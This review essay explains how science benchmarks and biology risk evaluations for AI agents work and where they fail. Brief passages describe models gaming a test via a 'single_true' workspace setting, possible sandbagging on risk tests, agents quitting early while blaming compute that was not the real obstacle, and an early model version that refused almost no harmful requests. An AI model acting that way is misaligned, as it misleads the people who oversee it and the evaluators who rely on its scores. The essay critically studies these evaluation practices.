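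The corrected benchmark is nearly saturated when models get the expert's background information. Without it, the share of problems solved falls from 90.6% to 65.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 87.5% to 51.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these failures come from missing knowledge. Others resemble a failure in LatchBio's tests, where agents changed swapped labels back to match what textbooks predict. One problem specifies an unusual version of a standard method for solving equations, and all three models that Hu and colleagues examined replaced it with the textbook version.

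### ReplicationBench: reproducing a paper in astrophysics

Astronomers often publish their data and code, and much of their work needs no laboratory, so agents can try to reproduce whole studies. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they succeed. It covers 20 peer-reviewed papers, each with an author who agreed to help. The main calculations had to run in under six hours on a modest computer. Where a few steps needed more, the authors supplied intermediate results.

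An author usually divided the paper into tasks so that an agent that completed them would have reproduced the main findings. There are 111 tasks in all, each with a numerical answer and a difficulty rating from 1 (a few minutes for an expert) to 9 (several weeks). In an easy task, the agent counts the stars in a catalogue from the Gaia space telescope that meet four conditions, including a reliable distance and a position within 250 parsecs of the Sun. The answer is 864,268. In one of the hardest, the agent must build a program that calculates gravity among many particles and measure the program's typical error.

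The author also sets a tolerance, because two correct programs can give slightly different results if they sample at random or round differently. A task may ask for several numbers, such as an estimate and the ends of its uncertainty range, and the agent gets credit only if all of them are within tolerance. BixBench3, the biological counterpart, instead applies one pass mark to every file. An author knows best how much a result can reasonably vary, but each tolerance depends on one team's judgement and may be too generous or too strict.

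The agent receives the paper with the relevant results masked. Unmasking them raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 46% but did not raise GPT-5's. Ye and colleagues also had the models guess the answers without tools for running code. The models got at most 8.3% right, so memory explains only part of the scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, averaging 22%, or 39% counting only its best attempts. These models are now more than a year old, but their failures are still instructive because ten of the papers' authors read the agents' records and described what went wrong.

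- **Giving up early:** o3's median run lasted five minutes, although the limit was six hours. Agents often blamed a lack of computing power that was not the real obstacle.
- **Wrong science:** One study separates the light from gas in galaxies into a narrow and a broad component, and measures the gas behind the broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated them correctly at first. In the next task it fitted only one component and recorded the broad one as absent, and it later mixed measurements from the two.
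- **Poor execution:** Some programs ran out of time or memory, and others could not read an old file format.

A non-specialist would have trouble spotting the galaxy error because the code ran and produced plausible numbers. A numerical check would show that the result was wrong without showing the cause.

Newer tests suggest that agents still make good progress on far more studies than they complete. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several disciplines, GPT-6 Astra earned 59.1% of the available credit but passed the 90% mark for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish on PRBench, which uses physics papers, although that result comes from older models.

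Replication also gives no credit for improving on the original. *NatureBench* (2026) measures improvement by comparing the agent's result with the best one published in a *Nature*-family paper. Claude Opus 4.7 matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8%.

### CompMat-Bench: simulating a material

Simulating a crystal can take days on a large computer, so repeating the simulation for every agent would take a lot of computing time. For *CompMat-Bench*, Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) ran the simulations beforehand. They divided 15 recent studies into 94 tasks. In 30, the agent prepares the input files for a simulation, which is not then run. In 29, it analyses the output of a completed simulation, and in the other 35 it does a lighter calculation from start to finish.

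One study concerns chromium nitride, a crystal whose magnetic order can carry waves called magnons. In the first task, the agent prepares a quantum calculation of the crystal's electrons. In the second, it gets the output and works out how strongly the magnetism of neighbouring atoms interacts. In the third, it calculates the magnons' energies, including a gap between two of them. The reference value for the gap is 6.1272 meV, and the usual tolerance is 10%, so any answer from about 5.51 to 6.74 meV passes that check.

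The benchmark has 1,191 such checks, with a median of 12 per task, and an agent must pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues tried to write rules that accept solutions besides their own.

| Type of check | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | A precision setting must reach a minimum, and a higher one also passes |
| Decisive settings only | The grader checks the settings for magnetism only if the material is magnetic |
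| Physical equivalence | A crystal still matches if the agent has shifted every atom by the same distance |
| Exact match | A whole number or a sign must be the same |

The reference values sometimes differ from the published ones, mostly because the papers leave out some of their settings. Zhang and colleagues reran the calculations, so they know that their values follow from the settings in the task. Passing shows that the agent carried out the calculation correctly, but only an experiment can show whether the theory describes the real crystal.

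The best agent passed 92 of the 94 tasks, so single tasks barely separate the leading models. Zhang and colleagues made harder versions by combining related tasks into eight workflows, in which the agent runs everything itself, and removing some of the advice on method. On these workflows, Gemini 4 Argon passed 88% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 75% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 54%.

In the chromium nitride workflow, nine of the 15 failed runs printed a clear warning sign. The reported spread of the electrons' states was four to eight times as large as in successful runs, or the calculation had not converged. The agents continued anyway, and some later values were wrong by more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers learn to recognise such signs through practice and rarely write them down.

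### When is a molecule right?

Chemistry software can quickly check whether a molecule is theoretically possible. It reads the molecule's SMILES code, reconstructs the atoms and bonds, and tests whether each atom has an allowed number of bonds. The code CC(C)(C)(C)C fails because it gives one carbon atom five bonds, and carbon normally forms four.

The software must also recognise the same molecule when it is written differently. Furfural, a liquid made from plant sugars, is both O=Cc1ccco1 and c1cc(oc1)C=O. A program can convert both codes to one standard form and check that they match. O=Cc1ccoc1 is a valid code for a different molecule, which has the same atoms and mass but one group at a different place on the ring. A benchmark that tested only validity or mass would wrongly accept it.

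Passing these checks doesn't make a molecule useful. *DBMol* (2026), which describes a method for designing molecules that bind to a chosen protein, points out that a valid molecule can still be unstable, implausible or difficult to make. The method has an optional step that replaces each design with a similar molecule that known types of reaction can produce. The replacement may no longer fit the protein, so its predicted binding needs checking again. The binding is still only a prediction, and a drug must also reach its target in the body without doing too much damage elsewhere.

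In a medicinal chemistry task from ScienceAgentBench, the agent trains a model to rank existing antiviral drugs for use against COVID, and passes if the model's top five match those of the reference program. Passing shows that the agent built a similar model, but it is not evidence that any of the five drugs helps patients.

Agents have had mixed results on tasks that require a longer series of experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* tested ten models on six research problems, with three trials per model on each problem. The models succeeded in 12 of 30 trials on Suzuki coupling, a common reaction for joining carbon-based molecules, but in 5 of 30 on coercivity, a magnet's resistance to losing its magnetism. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three of its Suzuki trials and one of three on coercivity.

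### FrontierScience: short answers and rubrics

OpenAI's FrontierScience provides no tools or files, but it scores answers in physics, chemistry and biology in two contrasting ways. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) published 160 of its questions and kept the rest private to detect leakage.

The Olympiad part has 100 public questions by former medallists and coaches from international science competitions. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. In one physics question, two heavy bodies circle each other at a distance R, and the model must find a point beyond the heavier one where a small third body would stay in place. If α is the lighter body's share of the total mass, the answer to first order in α is

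x = −R(1 + 5α/12).

When α is 0.01, the point is about 1.004R from the centre of mass. The model grader, GPT-5, only checks whether an answer is equivalent to this formula.

The Research part has 60 public questions, 20 per field, each of which should take a scientist at least three to five hours. Researchers wrote a ten-point rubric for each question, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points. The rubric for a question about waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles, awards points for particular intermediate equations. A chemistry rubric awards half a point for explanations that are right but incomplete. Wang and colleagues consider rubrics less precise, so at least two other experts reviewed each research question, compared with one for most Olympiad questions.

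| Model | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | Not given |
| GPT-5 | Not given | 25% |

The models behind these launch scores have since had several successors. The two parts use different questions and different scoring, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much harder research is than a competition. A model that earned six points on every research question would score zero. Wang and colleagues discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, which lowers those models' scores. They also tested no human experts.

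More recent work uses rubrics to grade complete projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) asks agents to reconstruct physics research from start to finish. Experts write a rubric for the physics in each task. A second set of criteria, shared by all tasks, covers invented results, attempts to game the scoring, and the use of evidence.

### What a program can check in each field

When a benchmark checks answers numerically, a specialist has to choose the conventions, reference value and tolerance before the test begins. Mistakes in these choices are hard for others to see. Of the 192 defects in SciCode that could make correct solutions fail, 150 took specialist knowledge to find. In medicine and much of biology, specialists apply more of their judgement after the test, when they read the answers.

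*OpenProblemBench* (2026) notes that the expected results for the tasks in SciCode, ScienceAgentBench and FrontierScience were already known when the tasks were built. For an unsolved problem, checking a proof or a working design can sometimes be easier than finding one.

| Field | What a program can check | What still needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whether a data file matches the published one, or a DNA design works in simulation | Whether a different analysis is also sound, and what the result means |
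| Medicine | Whether an order has the right drug, dose and patient | Whether the whole plan is safe and leaves out nothing important |
| Chemistry | Whether a structure is valid and matches the reference | Whether the molecule is stable, possible to make and worth making |
| Materials | Whether the settings and calculated properties fall within set ranges | Whether the theory suits the material, and whether an odd intermediate value signals a fault |
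| Physics | Whether a number, formula or function gives the expected result | Whether the assumptions hold, and which conventions the question must state |
| Astronomy | Whether a count or estimate is within the author's tolerance | How wide that tolerance should be, and whether the agent followed the right method |

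## What a score says about real work and risk

Even with correct reference answers and a fair grader, a score depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent would pass half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 20 of them. If p is the true pass rate and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of one run is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. About 95% of such runs would score within two standard errors of the truth, between 28% and 72%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

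BixBench3 has 20 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 0.5 could be as high as 11 points, though partial credit makes scores vary less. The benchmark's best score rose by 4.3 points between August and October 2026, which could easily be due to chance.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. The gap between the scores then depends only on the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If one model passes four tasks that the other fails, and fails two that the other passes, it leads by ten percentage points on a 20-task benchmark. But two equally good models would split six such tasks at least that unevenly 69% of the time.

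These calculations treat the tasks as a random sample of real work, which they rarely are. BixBench3's tasks come mostly from well-documented studies of gene activity, and standard errors don't account for how those studies differ from other research.

### One success or reliable success

Scores vary partly because some tasks suit an agent better than others, and partly because the agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the benchmark reduces only the variation between runs. The table shows three hypothetical agents that each pass an average of 50% of attempts on a 20-task benchmark.

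| Agent's chance of passing | Standard error, one run | Standard error, five runs | Tasks passed at least once in five | Tasks passed all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 11 points | 5 points | 97% | 3% |
| 80% on half the tasks, 20% on the rest | 11 points | 8 points | 84% | 16% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 11 points | 11 points | 50% | 50% |

A score from a single run doesn't show whether an agent is equally likely to succeed on every task or is reliable on some and poor on others. A hospital would much prefer the second kind of agent, provided it knew which tasks the agent could do. On PhysicianBench, which tests agents on patient records, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 10% on all three (0.463³), so it must have been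 reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

The score that matters depends on the work. A chemist who can cheaply test every design may need only one good design, while a researcher who cannot check the result needs an agent that is right every time. BioMysteryBench's repeated attempts show that an agent's rate of succeeding at least once can be much higher than its rate of succeeding every time.

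### What expert baselines compare

The experts that models are compared with are also a sample, and often a small one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares it with 36 virologists on one test, 19 laboratory scientists on another and 12 on a third. For these tests, OpenAI uses the experts' 80th percentile, the score that four out of five of them do not exceed. Among 12 people, that is close to the third-best score. Even if the 12 were chosen at random, the third best could rank anywhere from about the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all qualified scientists (a 95% interval).

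The scoring rule also lowers experts' scores. The virologists took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The virologists averaged 22.1%. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The comparison with models is fair because they face the same rule, but the score is a poor measure of how much virologists know.

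Human baselines also depend on working conditions. LAB-Bench allowed tools for the humans but not for the models, while Microsoft's physicians could not consult references or colleagues. People paid by the hour have little reason to persist with a tedious question, and a tight time limit penalises those who would normally check their answers. OpenAI describes its experts' qualifications but not their pay, time limits or tools, so its baselines are best read as the scores of some qualified people under unstated conditions.

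### How quickly biology benchmarks saturate

Several biology benchmarks lost much of their value within about a year.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench | 17%, early 2025 | 52.2%, February 2026 |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 88.7%, February 2026 | 98%, April 2026 |
| LABBench2 | 60.9%, early 2026 | 82.1%, August 2026 |
| BixBench3 | 0.48, August 2026 | 0.523, October 2026 |
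| VCT | 57.8%, September 2026 | About 61%, November 2026 |

These gains come only partly from better models. Harnesses also improved, leakage may have raised scores, and BixBench's near-perfect scores came only after experts had removed or corrected faulty questions.

Models passed the experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests some time ago, and in April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all its expert scores. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave record scores on three of four such tests in mid-2026. Progress has since been uneven. On World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.6%. The latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained about three points on the VCT. SecureBio runs each question at least ten times, but the standard error on that test could still be as high as 2.7 points.

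A benchmark can stop being useful when scores are still well below 100%. OpenAI is considering retiring a troubleshooting test because it may be close to saturation, although GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on it. The system card does not explain why the ceiling would be so low. Faulty questions are one possible reason, as with SciCode.

### A trial with 153 novices

A model that beats virologists on a written test may still do little to help someone working in a lab. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on working with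 language models.

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial.

Participants worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks: pipetting, growing cells, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, cloning and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

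| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The difference in the main outcome was not significant, but too few people finished for the trial to settle whether AI affected completion. The confidence interval runs from a completion rate three quarters lower with AI than without it to one more than two and a half times as high. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds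 of completion.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they did not adjust for testing several outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

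#### Why high scores helped so little

Most benchmark questions come from experts and use technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the other group but did not order the right ones any sooner. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like.

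As with the AI adviser in Kenyan clinics, the result depended on both the advice and what people did with it. The trial can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores helped more, because participants could switch freely between models.

#### What it means for agents of late 2026

The benefit could be considerably larger today than it was in the trial. All the models tested now have much stronger successors, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Wrong DNA sequences held back the cloning task, and agents that can run code make such errors less often. The trial also tested conversations with a chatbot, not agents that analyse a person's data unaided or run laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

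Other obstacles remain. A better model does not give a novice manual dexterity, and GPT-6 Astra still misread gels and miscounted colonies in BioBasicsBench. The trial also made the work easier than it would be elsewhere, since Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to link the tasks into one project. The trial gives no evidence about how much AI helps trained scientists.

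### How developers use biology scores before a release

Knowledge that helps a biologist fix an experiment could also help someone who wants to cause harm, so AI companies test models for it before release. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two risk levels for biology, High and Critical. A model rated High needs extra safeguards. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High when it launched in July 2025 and activated the safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

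For the High level, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge on GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

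Three thresholds are set at the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores. The 80% threshold for unwritten knowledge is based on the experts' most common answer to each question. This is a harder standard because individual errors partly cancel out in a group.

The result on that test depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI trains its models to decline some of these questions, and it counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on what the model could do. A refusal counts as a failure on a benchmark of usefulness, but counting it as correct makes sense here because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. SecureBio leaves out refused questions. If every refusal had originally scored zero, that method would give GPT-6 Astra 86% on the test of unwritten knowledge (38 of 44 answered questions), still above the threshold.

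GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily", adding that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. That caveat fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models with excellent scores gave novices at most modest help. But it is still reasonable for written tests to trigger safeguards, because a developer who waited for proof of harm would act too late.

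The open-ended ProtocolQA questions come from LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse built to measure progress towards useful research assistants, but the skill they test can also be treated as a risk. OpenAI's addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6 includes ProtocolQA in its section on risk, which follows a section on beneficial capabilities.

#### Thresholds for the Critical level

The tests for the Critical level mostly check predictions against laboratory measurements. In one, the model is given the effects of about half of 411 single changes to a well-studied human protein on the protein's function, and predicts the effects of the rest. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also scored below the threshold on the other three tests.

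OpenAI set these thresholds provisionally, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. They are much less certain than the High thresholds, which correspond to scores people achieved. Nobody has shown that a score of 0.60 separates dangerous models from safe ones.

#### GPT-6.2 and the outside testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates tests that inform the High and Critical ratings from tests that are only informational. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's conclusion that both new models are High in biology, the same rating as ChatGPT agent 16 months earlier. He notes that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose a little overall on the Critical tests. He also worries that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, in which case a low score would be falsely reassuring.

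Turner describes two newer informational tests. EUREKA-Bench has a model invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores their accuracy and novelty separately. In the other, from Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on its own, using harmless organisms. OpenAI has no threshold for this test yet. Two experts in pandemic science also tested the model with minimal, open-ended prompts and judged it weak at coming up with new ideas about threats.

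SecureBio tested the model separately, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear step up in biological ability. On the VCT, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are together at the top of SecureBio's chart, far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. Because both models took the same test, their scores can be compared in a way that results from each company's internal tests cannot. In ReproBAIT, agents rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the task.

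SecureBio's most important finding came from a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. With OpenAI's separate filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them, although earlier models had refused all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all throughout. A knowledge score measures what a model can do, so it would not have exposed this failure to refuse.

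### Secret tests and outside checks

Many of the tests behind these decisions are unpublished.

| Test | What is not public |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | The 60 questions |
| TroubleshootingBench | The laboratory protocols behind its questions |
| Three of the four Critical tests | The experimental data |
| Bio-Probe | The 21 experimental results |

Secrecy protects against leakage and keeps sensitive questions away from people who might misuse them.

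When a test is kept private, outsiders can't look for mistakes. Independent reviewers found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam and BixBench only because the questions were available. In a test of risk, a wrong reference answer is especially troublesome because it usually lowers the score and makes a capable model look safer than it is. Noisy laboratory data have a similar effect. If the measurements of the human protein are noisy enough, even a perfect understanding of the protein might not be enough to reach an R² of 0.60, and outsiders can't check whether it would be.

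OpenAI found and disclosed flaws in two of its own tests. In one, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins binds to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one did from a workspace setting whose name contained "single_true". The other test scored DNA designs using another AI model's predictions, so a system could score well by copying that model's mistakes. OpenAI is retiring both tests. Outsiders could not have found the first flaw because the data were proprietary.

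Independent testers with early access are a partial remedy. SecureBio chose its own methods, published its main scores, and compared its work with a public standard for such assessments. But it had little time. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It also depended on OpenAI for access to the versions without safeguards.

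A company can keep its questions secret and still publish how many experts answered them, under what conditions, how often the experts disagreed, and how many errors a review found, because none of that would help a model memorise the answers. OpenAI publishes some of this information, such as the number of experts for most of the High tests, but omits much of the rest.
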